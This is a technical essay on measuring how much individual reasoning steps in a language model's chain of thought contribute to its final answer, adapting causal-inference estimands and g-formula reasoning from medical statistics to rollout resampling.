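# Estimating the Causal Contribution of Individual Reasoning Steps to Model Outcomes

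## Reasoning traces, rollouts and treatments that unfold over time

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to hundreds of sentences of plans, calculations, doubts and checks. The causal contribution of a step is how much the final answer depends on it. To estimate this, researchers usually keep the trace up to some point, change or remove the next step, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the resulting answers.

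Estimating what one reasoning step contributed closely resembles an older problem in medical statistics: estimating what one dose of a drug contributed when a doctor chose every later dose based on how the patient was doing. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and their definitions apply to reasoning traces with little change.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

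$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The number $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87 percent and reduces the last token's to almost zero. At a temperature of 2, the top token's probability is 45 percent and the last token's is 8 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

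Top-p sampling cuts off the tail. The program sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, gives all other tokens a probability of zero, and rescales the rest. Why not simply keep the best ten? *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the reason: a fixed number of candidates lets in gibberish when the model is nearly certain and shuts out good options when it is not. The top-p set adjusts itself. With $p$ at 0.95, the toy vocabulary keeps three tokens at a temperature of 1 and only two at 0.5. (Programs usually apply the temperature first and top-p second, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).)

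A model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to different traces and different answers. The prefix is the question plus all the text written so far, and a rollout is one continuation sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. The prefix and the sampling settings fix the probability of every possible continuation, which is the product of its token probabilities. Continuations can be thousands of tokens long, and there are too many to sum over, so researchers estimate the probability of an answer by sampling rollouts. If 47 of 50 rollouts from a prefix end in the same answer, the estimated probability of that answer given the prefix is 94 percent.

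Sampling settings differ between studies. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used traces averaging 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, with 100 rollouts per sentence at a temperature of 0.6. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 50 rollouts per prefix at a temperature of 1.0. Both set top-p to 0.95. A step's effect is therefore specific to a model and its settings, and changing the temperature could change the effect even if the trace stays the same.

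### Why reading a trace is not enough

Reading a reasoning trace may not show which steps affected the answer. Du and colleagues sampled rollouts from each prefix of a model's long solution to a competition geometry problem and recorded how often the rollouts reached the model's original answer. Two steps in the solution are similarly worded self-checks. At step 220 the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and goes back to check. At step 305 it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first self-check did not change the probability of reaching the original answer, but the second raised it from about 52 percent to about 94 percent because it uncovered a sign error in the placement of a single point.

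The two sentences are similar, but the second names a specific possible error, that point A was misplaced, and in hindsight it looks like the better check. We can't tell from the sentence alone, however, whether point A was in fact misplaced, or whether the model would have caught the error a few lines later without this check.

One hand-picked pair proves little, but Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran a broader test in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took traces from two open models solving school-level word problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed in meaning when the model rewrote it. Then they showed 80 people the traces and asked which of four earlier sentences had made the difference. People picked the right one 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on questions where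 at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40 percent of the time.

This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because readers were not asked to find the steps that change the final answer. In one of the test questions, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's next sentence is a remark about what to find first instead of a statement of the length of a sprint. Readers missed causal influences like this one, which affects the order in which the model says things.

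Du and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges could tell from the text which steps were consequential. They called a step consequential if it shifted the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. On their main set of mathematics problems, about 1.8 percent of the steps produced by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, met that threshold. The best off-the-shelf judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained on measured effects reached roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 percent of it on traces that ended in a right one. The text therefore carries some information about which steps matter, but much more about mistakes than about steps that lead to a right answer.

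Even a well-written trace does not show whether a step mattered. That depends on what the model would have written instead, and the trace records only what the model did write.

This bears on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer. A trace can be easy to follow and correct in every line without being faithful.

### Potential outcomes and confounders

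Statistics has a standard vocabulary for describing what would have happened under a different action. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce it with a patient named Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant. The transplant is the treatment, the action whose effect is in question, and death or survival is the outcome. Zeus has two potential outcomes, $Y^{1}$ with the transplant and $Y^{0}$ without it. If he would have lived without the transplant, then the transplant caused his death.

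No one can observe both outcomes for the same person. Zeus had the transplant, so we can't observe his $Y^{0}$ or calculate the transplant's effect on him. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect in a population, $E[Y^{1}] - E[Y^{0}]$, which is the average outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the average outcome if no one did.

Comparing treated people with untreated people gives that average only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and often they are not. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (Ghosheh, Gögl and Zhu, 2024) gives the example that doctors tend to prescribe stronger drugs to sicker patients. Sicker patients do worse on any drug, so a naive comparison makes strong drugs look harmful. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning the treatment at random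 removes the problem because treatment then doesn't depend on severity. Without random assignment, the usual remedy is regression adjustment, which in effect compares patients of equal severity.

### When the doctor responds to the last dose

Regression adjustment works well for a treatment that happens once but can fail for one that unfolds over time. HIV care is the classic example. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (Rop, Maposa and colleagues, 2025) describes how, until 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, had dropped below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count. Earlier treatment therefore affected each test result, which in turn affected later treatment.

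The test result confounds the effect of the later doses unless the analyst adjusts for it. But adjusting for it means comparing patients who have the same result, which leaves out any effect the earlier dose had by changing that result.

Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, illustrate this with a numerical example of a million hypothetical patients. Each patient may take a drug at the start and again later, with a viral load test in between, and the outcome is the final CD4 count. By construction, taking both doses rather than neither raises the count by 50 cells per cubic millimetre. Regression estimates this effect as 60.9 when it ignores the test and 42.6 when it adjusts for it.

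Among patients in their data who had a low viral load at the test and skipped the second dose, those who had taken the first dose average about 105 cells and those who had not average about 87, a difference of 18. The true effect of the first dose alone is 25. The other 7 cells come through the test result, because the first dose raises the share of patients with a high viral load from 39 to 61 percent, and a high viral load goes with about 32 more cells at the end. (This link is medically backwards, but the patients are imaginary and the example only illustrates the arithmetic.) Comparing only patients with the same test result leaves those 7 cells out of the estimate.

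Adjustment can also introduce a subtler problem called collider bias. Suppose unmeasured frailty affects both the test result and the final outcome. A patient who took the drug and still tested badly is probably frailer than a patient who tested just as badly without it. Matching patients on their test results then compares frailer people on the drug with sturdier people off it.

The errors can also be substantial in real data. *Marginal Structural Models for Estimating the Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy* covers 1,763 people with HIV in two American studies. A standard regression that adjusted for the latest test results estimated the benefit of a year's continuous treatment at 26 cells. A method designed for the feedback between tests and treatment estimated it at 71, in agreement with randomized trials. Zidovudine, an early HIV drug, looked deadly under simpler analyses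 but was probably protective. In *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine* (2000), the unadjusted death rate among treated men was 3.6 times the rate among untreated men. Adjusting for their condition at the outset lowered the ratio to 2.3, and a method that also handles the changing test results lowered it to 0.7, with a confidence interval that just reaches 1.0.

James Robins (1986) gave the general account of the problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, using the example of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Workers in poor health tend to leave the job, which ends their exposure, and poor health also raises their risk of death. The people with the longest exposure are therefore disproportionately healthy, and standard analyses may understate the harm "whether or not one adjusts" for leaving work. Robins's method, which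 rests on what statisticians now call the g-formula, found an effect of arsenic on deaths from lung cancer and from all causes that the standard methods had missed.

### Steps as treatments

A reasoning trace has the same structure as a course of treatment, and the terms translate almost one for one.

| Course of treatment | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| The patient's history up to a visit | The prefix |
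| The treatment at that visit | The step |
| The doctor's prescribing habits | The model's probabilities for the next step, at a given temperature and top-p |
| Later test results and doses | Later steps |
| The patient's outcome | The final answer |

The fourth row omits a complication. In a clinic, the test result and the dose are separate, but a single sentence in a trace can be both, since it describes the current state of the calculation and also changes how it proceeds.

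Comparing finished traces that contain a self-check with those that do not has the same two faults as the HIV regressions. If models write self-checks mostly when a calculation is going badly, self-checks will look harmful, just as strong drugs do when they go mostly to sicker patients. If an analyst then adjusts for the state of the calculation after the self-check, the comparison leaves out the benefit of any errors the self-check corrected.

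Others have drawn parts of this parallel. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adapts the average treatment effect to single reasoning steps. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) proposes, as future work, to treat a whole sequence of reasoning actions as sequential treatments, with a controller that picks each action at random to rule out hidden confounding.

Researchers who study traces also have an advantage over doctors. Zeus lives through January 1 only once, but a researcher can return to the same prefix and have the model continue from it repeatedly, with or without the step. The rollouts replace the population of patients, and the rise from 52 to 94 percent at step 305 is a difference between two averages over rollouts. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, therefore advise studying the distribution of rollouts rather than any single one.

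Hernán and Robins conclude that the average effect of a time-varying treatment has no unique definition, so an analyst has to name the two plans being compared. With a single dose, there are only two options to compare, but a drug that a doctor can give or withhold at each of 60 monthly visits has $2^{60}$ fixed schedules, even before counting plans that respond to test results. Similarly, the effect of step 305 depends on what replaces it and on whether later steps can change in response.

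## Which effect of a step is being estimated

Researchers who report "the contribution of a step" may mean any of several quantities. The quantity a study is designed to measure is called its estimand, and two careful studies of the same step can get different results simply because their estimands differ.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a model begins a problem by writing a plan half of the time. It may then check its work, which it does 25 percent of the time after a plan and 75 percent of the time without one. Its chance of reaching the right answer depends on both choices:

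| | Check | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No plan | 0.8 | 0.2 |

How much does the plan contribute? Each of these answers is correct:

| Quantity | Comparison | Value for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Plan versus whatever the model usually does | 0.05 |
| Contrast | Plan versus no plan, with later steps free to respond | 0.10 |
| Controlled direct effect | Plan versus no plan, with the check forced or barred in both | 0.10 or 0.50 |
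| Effect of absent content | Plan versus a trace in which no plan ever appears | 0.55, on an added assumption |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Share of runs that succeed with the plan and would fail without it | Between 0.10 and 0.35 |

### Advantage and contrast

The advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. Let $s$ be the prefix and $a$ the step, and let a rollout earn a reward of 1 if it ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. The value $V(s)$ is the average reward when the model continues freely from the prefix, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward when it continues from the prefix plus the step. The advantage is the difference:

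$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The model succeeds with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.7 = 0.75$ after a plan and $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$ without one. It plans half of the time, so $V$ is 0.70 and the plan's advantage is 0.05.

Du and colleagues mostly reward a rollout for matching the model's original answer rather than for being correct, and they call the result self-advantage. A sentence that leads the model into an error it never corrects can have a positive self-advantage even though it lowers the chance of a correct answer.

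The contrast compares the step with a particular alternative, $b$:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

For the plan, this difference is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. It is a total effect because the model can respond to either step in everything it writes afterwards.

The advantage makes a vaguer comparison, but it doesn't require choosing a specific alternative to the step. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) compare each action with "what would have happened normally", because it is unclear which action to compare against when there are more than two. But the advantage does depend on how often the model takes the step.

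Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes $a$, and let $Q(s,\neg a)$ be its average success when it writes something else. Then

$$V(s) = p\,Q(s,a) + (1-p)\,Q(s,\neg a)$$

and subtracting this from $Q(s,a)$ gives

$$A(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\neg a)\big]$$

The advantage is the contrast multiplied by the chance that the model would have done something else. For the plan, that is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If a model writes a step 99 percent of the time and the contrast is 0.90, the advantage is only 0.009, because the model's usual success rate already includes nearly all of the step's benefit.

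Pan and colleagues give another example, a toy environment in which an agent repeatedly chooses between up, which earns one point, and down, which earns nothing. Neither choice affects what happens later, so going up is always worth exactly one point more than going down. But the advantage of going up is one minus the probability of going up, so it is only 0.01 for an agent that goes up 99 percent of the time.

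The formula also depends on what counts as the same step. A model can word one plan in thousands of ways, so any exact sentence has a tiny probability and $1-p$ is close to 1. The contrast then compares that sentence with every other wording, most of which may state the same plan. If $a$ instead stands for every sentence that states the plan, $p$ may be close to 1 and the contrast much larger. The advantage is the same in both cases if the paraphrases work equally well.

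When Bogdan and colleagues resample a sentence, the replacement can mean the same as the original, which gives little information about whether the original mattered. They therefore keep only rollouts in which the replacement differs in meaning. With this filter, they compare the original step with a different step rather than with the model's usual behaviour. They measure the effect as a distance between answer distributions, not as a difference in success.

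The choice affects which steps can count as consequential. Du and colleagues set a ten-point threshold for a consequential step and apply it to the step's advantage. A contrast cannot exceed 1, so the advantage cannot exceed $1-p$. If paraphrases work equally well, a step whose content the model states more than nine times in ten cannot be consequential by this standard, however much the outcome depends on it.

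The advantages along a trace sum to the total change in the chance of success, because the prefix after one step is the starting point for the next. If the model plans and then checks, its chance of success rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and then to 0.90, so the advantages are 0.05 and 0.15. The corresponding contrasts are 0.10 and 0.20, which sum to 0.30, more than the actual rise of 0.20.

(Outside pure text, the sum needs a further term for luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the advantage function of nature. It is zero for a model that only writes, because the next prefix is just the old one plus the new step, but an agent that uses outside tools would need it.)

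### Whether later steps may respond

The plan raises success by 0.10 when the model checks its work and by 0.50 when it does not, but the overall contrast is only 0.10 because the plan also makes a check less likely. Unplanned traces succeed 65 percent of the time only because the model checks them so often. If the model checked them just 25 percent of the time, as it does planned traces, they would succeed 35 percent of the time and the plan would add 0.40.

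A controlled direct effect removes this response by fixing the later step. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$$

where $Y(1,m)$ is the outcome when a researcher applies the treatment and also sets the intermediate variable to $m$. With the check forced, the plan's direct effect is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10. With the check barred, it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.50.

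A step has a separate direct effect for each way of fixing the later steps, and a long trace has an enormous number of these. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), one variable has a controlled direct effect on another if changing the first changes the second while the remaining variables are held fixed at some setting. A step that has no effect at one setting may therefore still have a direct effect at another.

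*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect only when there is no interaction, meaning that the treatment's direct effect does not vary with the intermediate variable. The plan's direct effect varies a lot, so the subtraction, which gives either 0 or −0.40, can't be used to find its indirect effect.

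Controlled direct effects do not split the total effect into parts, but *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* places them among the effects that an experiment could in principle measure. For a reasoning trace, a researcher would write the same check into the planned and unplanned traces, then count the right answers. However, the model may not treat inserted text as it would treat its own.

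Studies of reasoning traces estimate both total and direct effects. Bogdan and colleagues describe their resampling measure of one sentence's influence on another as a total effect, and they separately block the model's attention to a sentence to isolate its direct effects. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* removes all later steps. It alters the numbers in a step, makes the model answer immediately, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. It does this with the earlier steps intact to measure what it calls necessity, and again with their numbers also altered to measure what it calls sufficiency. The final score is the average size of the two changes. A planning step whose benefit comes through later steps could therefore score close to zero.

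Some definitions are less conventional. In *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) define a causal effect as the difference between setting the earlier steps and only observing them, and they have a language model score it out of 100. In statistics, that difference would ordinarily measure confounding.

### Excursions in mobile-health trials

Researchers who test health apps face the same choices. In a micro-randomized trial, an app randomly sends or withholds a message, and may do this hundreds or thousands of times for each participant. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton et al., 2021) describes HeartSteps, an app that sent sedentary people suggestions to walk or move about. To measure the effect of one suggestion, researchers have to decide what to assume about the suggestions that follow.

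Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, let the app carry on as usual. They compare treating a person at time $t$ with not treating them, and leave every later treatment to the app's own random rule. For a person with the full history $h$, the effect on a later outcome $Y$ is

$$E[Y \mid h,\ \text{treated at } t] - E[Y \mid h,\ \text{untreated at } t]$$

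*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls such quantities causal excursion effects because they compare brief departures from the trial's protocol.

The excursion effect becomes the contrast of 0.10 when the prefix replaces the history and the model's own probabilities replace the app's rule. The advantage is the same effect multiplied by $1-p$. If the app's designers raised the chance of a message at one moment from 50 to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the excursion effect of that message would stay the same, but its advantage would fall to a fifth of its previous value.

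Researchers can also choose a different rule for the later treatments. The 2019 paper gives the example of sending one message and then none for some time. The equivalent for the plan is to compare planning with not planning when the model never checks afterwards, which gives 0.50. The total effect and the controlled direct effect are the same comparison under different rules for later steps. Boruvka and colleagues trace the idea to Robins's older models, which define the effect of one "blip" of treatment relative to a reference rule for all later treatments.

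An effect averaged over many histories depends on how often each history occurs. In the example, a check raises success by 0.20 after a plan and by 0.60 without one, and its average excursion effect over all traces is 0.40. If the model planned 90 percent of the time, the average would be 0.24, even though the effect in each situation would be unchanged. Boruvka and colleagues acknowledge that their estimand depends on how often treatments occur, which is unusual in causal inference, and recommend always reporting the treatment probabilities alongside the effect. The same advice applies to studies of reasoning traces.

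Macar and colleagues also average over traces, in a study of how a model screens résumés. They group similar sentences into clusters and calculate

$$\mathrm{Effect}(C) = E_{s_i \in C}\big[p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence of a trace, $C$ is a cluster, and "yes" is a decision to interview the candidate. The quantity is an advantage averaged over the places where the model wrote a sentence from $C$.

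In the example, a check is three times as valuable without a plan as it is after one, yet its advantage is 0.15 in both cases (0.90 − 0.75 after a plan and 0.80 − 0.65 without one). The advantage without a plan is smaller than it would otherwise be because the model already checks most of its unplanned work.

### Keeping an idea out of the whole trace

A model that skips a plan at the start may write one later. The contrast counts these late plans as part of what happens without the step, which makes sense if the question is about one sentence in one place. If the question is whether the idea matters, the comparison should be with traces in which the idea never appears:

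$$Q(s,a) - E[Y \mid s,\ \text{no step from here on has the content of } a]$$

Macar and colleagues use this comparison, again with a distance between answer distributions in place of the difference.

Suppose that when the model checks an unplanned trace, it does so by writing out the missing plan. Then the only traces with no plan anywhere are the unplanned ones that go unchecked, which succeed 20 percent of the time. The effect of the plan's content is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, more than five times the contrast. This is not a controlled direct effect, because the comparison restricts the later steps on only one side. It is also harder to estimate, since traces in which an idea never reappears may be unusual in other ways.

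### Necessity and sufficiency

The quantities so far compare averages, but lawyers and doctors often want to know about single cases, such as whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives three definitions for such questions. Let $x$ mean that the model planned and $x'$ that it did not, and let $y$ mean that it succeeded and $y'$ that it did not. A subscript marks the condition under which an outcome would occur, so $y_x$ means that the model would succeed if it planned.

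$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\ y'_{x'})$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of runs that would have failed without the plan, among those that had a plan and succeeded. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of runs that would have succeeded with a plan, among those that had no plan and failed. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all runs that would succeed with the plan and fail without it.

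Success rates alone do not determine these numbers, because each run has only one observed outcome. They do set limits:

$$\max\big(0,\ P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})\big) \le \mathrm{PNS} \le \min\big(P(y_x),\ P(y'_{x'})\big)$$

If the success rate is 0.75 with the plan and 0.65 without it, the PNS lies between 0.10 and 0.35. At the lower limit, the plan causes 10 runs in every 100 to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and causes none to fail. At the upper limit, it causes all 35 runs that would have failed to succeed, but causes 25 that would have succeeded to fail. The net gain is 10 runs in both cases. There is no confounding because the model samples the plan at random given the prefix, so the PN lies between 0.13 and 0.47 and the PS between 0.29 and 1.

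The usual way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the step never turns a success into a failure. The PNS then equals the contrast. This is a doubtful assumption for the plan, which makes the model less likely to check its work and could easily spoil a run that a check would have saved. (It also takes some care to say what "the same run" without the plan would be, when the model samples every token at random.)

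Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply these definitions to reasoning steps. They start from a trace that reaches the right answer, replace one step with an alternative of different meaning, and let a model continue from there several times. Under monotonicity, they show, the PNS is the success rate with the original trace minus the success rate after the replacement. Their working formula avoids monotonicity by assuming that the original trace always gives the right answer:

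$$\mathrm{PNS} = 1 - P(\text{right answer after the replacement})$$

They estimate this by having a model score each new continuation, and they delete steps that fall below a threshold.

The formula correctly compares a whole finished trace with a fresh attempt from the replacement onwards, but the original side includes all the later steps that happened to go well. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the plan in a successful trace would get 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, although writing a plan raises the success rate by only 0.10. A useless step in a successful trace would get 0.70 if the model succeeded only 30 percent of the time from that point.

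On hard problems, then, nearly every step should look necessary. Results from Yu and colleagues, who used Qwen-2.5-72B both to write the traces and to replace their steps, fit this prediction. On school-level problems, where the model began with 90 percent accuracy, pruning cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model began with 17 percent accuracy, and pruning cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This is weak evidence, because the method prunes only traces that end in the right answer, and traces for hard problems may also contain fewer unnecessary steps.

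The method does work as a way to shorten reasoning. A small model fine-tuned on 1,229 pruned traces averaged 33 steps per problem on a standard mathematics test, down from 77, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4 to 78.2 percent. Fine-tuning on unpruned traces gave higher accuracy, 81.6 percent, but the model averaged 55 steps.

### Can a required step score zero?

Du and colleagues argue that a step can have zero advantage even when the answer depends on it. They imagine a model that evaluates a logical expression well enough to reach the right answer from any point in its trace. One step works out a part of the expression that the answer depends on, and the model might have gone wrong if it had written something substantively different there. The step's advantage is still zero because the model was going to succeed anyway. They consider this "not a flaw", since we learn nothing new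 from the step about where the model will end up. A definition based on necessity would count the same step as important, because the model could get the answer wrong without it.

The formula linking advantage and contrast shows how both sides can be right. If the model always succeeds from a prefix, every continuation with a real chance of occurring must succeed, so the model almost never writes an alternative step that would ruin the answer. For example, when $p$ is 0.99 and the success rate is 1.0 after the step and 0.1 after any other, the contrast is 0.90 and the advantage is 0.009. Both sides accept these numbers but disagree about whether the contrast or the advantage should be called the step's importance.

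The advantage is easier to measure. When $p$ is 0.99, only about one in a hundred resampled steps will differ in meaning. Du and colleagues raise this objection to the filter that Bogdan and colleagues use. A researcher could instead write a wrong step by hand, but the result would then show how the model handles text it would almost never produce.

The advantage also has a serious limitation. Advantages along a trace add up to the change in the chance of success from start to finish. If a model is certain to succeed from the start, there is no change to divide among the steps, and in the logical example every step scores zero. That is reasonable if the aim is to find where a run succeeded or failed, but it is a poor guide to which steps the model can do without. The model may be certain to succeed only because it is certain to write the calculation out, and deleting every step with zero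 advantage would delete the whole calculation.

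## When resampling identifies that effect

Statisticians call an effect identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. An effect can be well defined without being identified, and in that case more rollouts make the estimate more precise but do not remove its bias.

Identifying the effects of treatments given over time usually requires consistency, sequential exchangeability and positivity. Analysts of medical records mostly have to assume that these conditions hold. When researchers resample from an exact prefix, sequential exchangeability follows from how language models work, but consistency and positivity can still fail.

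### The three conditions

*Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) states the conditions for patients whose treatment can change from visit to visit. Let $A_k$ be the treatment at visit $k$ and $L_k$ the patient's condition just before it. A bar marks a history, so $\bar A_k$ is every treatment up to visit $k$, and $Y^{\bar a}$ is the outcome under the treatment sequence $\bar a$.

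Consistency requires that $Y = Y^{\bar a}$ for anyone who received the sequence $\bar a$. It fails when one name covers several treatments. Olarte Parra and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial that compares chemotherapy with no chemotherapy. Unless the trial specifies the drug and the regimen, there is no single "outcome with chemotherapy", and "no chemotherapy" could mean anything from standard care to no follow-up.

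Sequential exchangeability requires that

$$Y^{\bar a} \perp A_k \mid \bar A_{k-1} = \bar a_{k-1},\ \bar L_k$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Among patients with the same recorded history, knowing who got the next dose tells us nothing about how they would fare under $\bar a$. The condition fails if a doctor notices something that never enters the record, such as frailty, and prescribes accordingly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Models for Time-Varying Treatments*, point out that nobody can test it in practice.

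Positivity requires that $P(A_k = a_k \mid \bar A_{k-1} = \bar a_{k-1}, \bar L_k) > 0$ for every history that can arise under the sequence of interest. If doctors treat every patient with a low CD4 count, the records contain no untreated patients with low counts, and no analysis can estimate how such patients would do without treatment.

### Rollouts as a simulation of the g-formula

When the conditions hold, Robins's g-formula gives the average outcome under any strategy $g$ for assigning treatment. Lin, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *gfoRmula*, write it in a form that, for patients who never drop out, comes to

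$$E[Y^{g}] = \sum_{\bar a}\sum_{\bar l} E[Y \mid \bar l, \bar a]\ \prod_{j=0}^{K} f(l_j \mid \bar l_{j-1}, \bar a_{j-1})\ f^{int}(a_j \mid \bar l_j, \bar a_{j-1})$$

The term $E[Y \mid \bar l, \bar a]$ is the average outcome among people with a particular history of test results and treatments. The term $f(l_j \mid \dots)$ is the probability of the next test result given everything before it. The term $f^{int}$ is the probability that the strategy assigns to the next treatment, and it replaces the probability that the doctors would choose that treatment. The product of these probabilities is the probability that a patient under the strategy would have that history. The sums are over all histories.

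Analysts use simulation because there are too many histories to add up. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) describes a version with two treatments and one test between them. The analyst fits one model that predicts the test result from the first treatment and another that predicts the outcome from the test result and both treatments. The analyst then simulates many test results under the chosen first treatment and averages the predicted outcomes. The estimate is wrong if either model is wrong.

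Rollouts do the same job without the fitted models. The language model that wrote the original trace also draws each new step, so its probabilities are the true $f(l_j \mid \dots)$ and not an estimate of them. Suppose the researcher sets a step $a$ after a prefix $h$ and leaves everything later to the model. The g-formula then shrinks to

$$E[Y^{a} \mid h] = \sum_{c} P(c \mid h, a)\, Y(c)$$

where $c$ is a possible continuation and $Y(c)$ is 1 if it ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. Each rollout draws one $c$ with exactly the probability in the formula, so the success rate over many rollouts converges on the sum.

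A researcher who wants a different rule for the later steps changes $f^{int}$. In the plan-and-check example, where the model checks its work less often after writing a plan, a researcher could pause every rollout before the possible check and flip a coin to decide whether the check happens. Planned traces would succeed 80 percent of the time and unplanned ones 50 percent, so the plan would add 0.30 to the success probability, compared with 0.10 without this intervention.

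Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, apply this kind of sampling well outside reasoning traces, to mazes, chess endgames and the acceptance of academic papers. They write each case as a string in causal order, with background facts $x$ first, then the actions, then the outcome $y$, and train a model to predict the next token. In the maze, the background is the starting position, the actions are the moves, and the outcome is the distance to the exit. To find the effect of the opening moves $a_1$, they sample the background and the remaining moves $a_2$ from the model $S$ times and average:

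$$p(Y = y \mid do(A_1 = a_1)) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_\theta\big(y \mid a_1, a_2^{(s)}, x^{(s)}\big)$$

The notation $do(A_1 = a_1)$ means that someone sets the opening moves rather than observing them, and $p_\theta$ is the trained model's probability. If $x$ is a fixed question and $a_2$ is the rest of a trace, the formula describes resampling from a prefix. Im and colleagues intervene only on the opening of a sequence, so the model can sample everything else given what comes before it.

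They also need assumptions that resampling does not. They assume that the causal diagram is known, that every variable in it has been observed, and that the trained model has learned the right probabilities. Their model imitates whatever process produced the mazes or the chess games. A reasoning trace comes from the model under study, so no second model is needed to imitate the process that produced it.

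### Why an exact prefix leaves no hidden confounder

A hidden confounder would have to influence both the next step and the final answer by some route that the prefix does not capture. The argument that no such route exists is short:

1. With its weights fixed, a model's internal state at any position is a function of the tokens before that position.
2. The next token depends only on that state and on a random number. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formalises text generation in this way, with a sampling function that takes the model's probabilities and a number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise writes the random noise as an explicit input to a causal model.
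3. The random number has nothing to do with the problem's difficulty or with the random numbers drawn later.
4. Two rollouts from the same prefix therefore start in the same state and can differ only in their random draws. If the researcher sets the next step, even the draw that would have chosen it drops out.

Resampling controls for problem difficulty, the most obvious confounder, because it compares rollouts with and without the step on the same problem and after the same prefix. Difficulty would otherwise confound the comparison, since a model both hesitates more and fails more on hard problems.

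A model may represent an error internally before writing it down, and that representation could easily influence both the next step and the answer. The model computes it from the prefix, so it is the same in every rollout from that prefix and is not a hidden confounder. A doctor's unrecorded hunch can be a confounder because it can differ between two patients with identical records.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove a formal version of this for agents that search a code repository, and call it "sequential randomization by construction". Their estimand is the contrast between two actions given the exact history. The proof needs three assumptions: the logged history must determine the model's input, the sampling noise must be independent of everything else, and the environment must respond in the same way on replay. The last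 assumption matters little for a model that only writes, but a lot for an agent that uses a live website, because pages may change before the replay.

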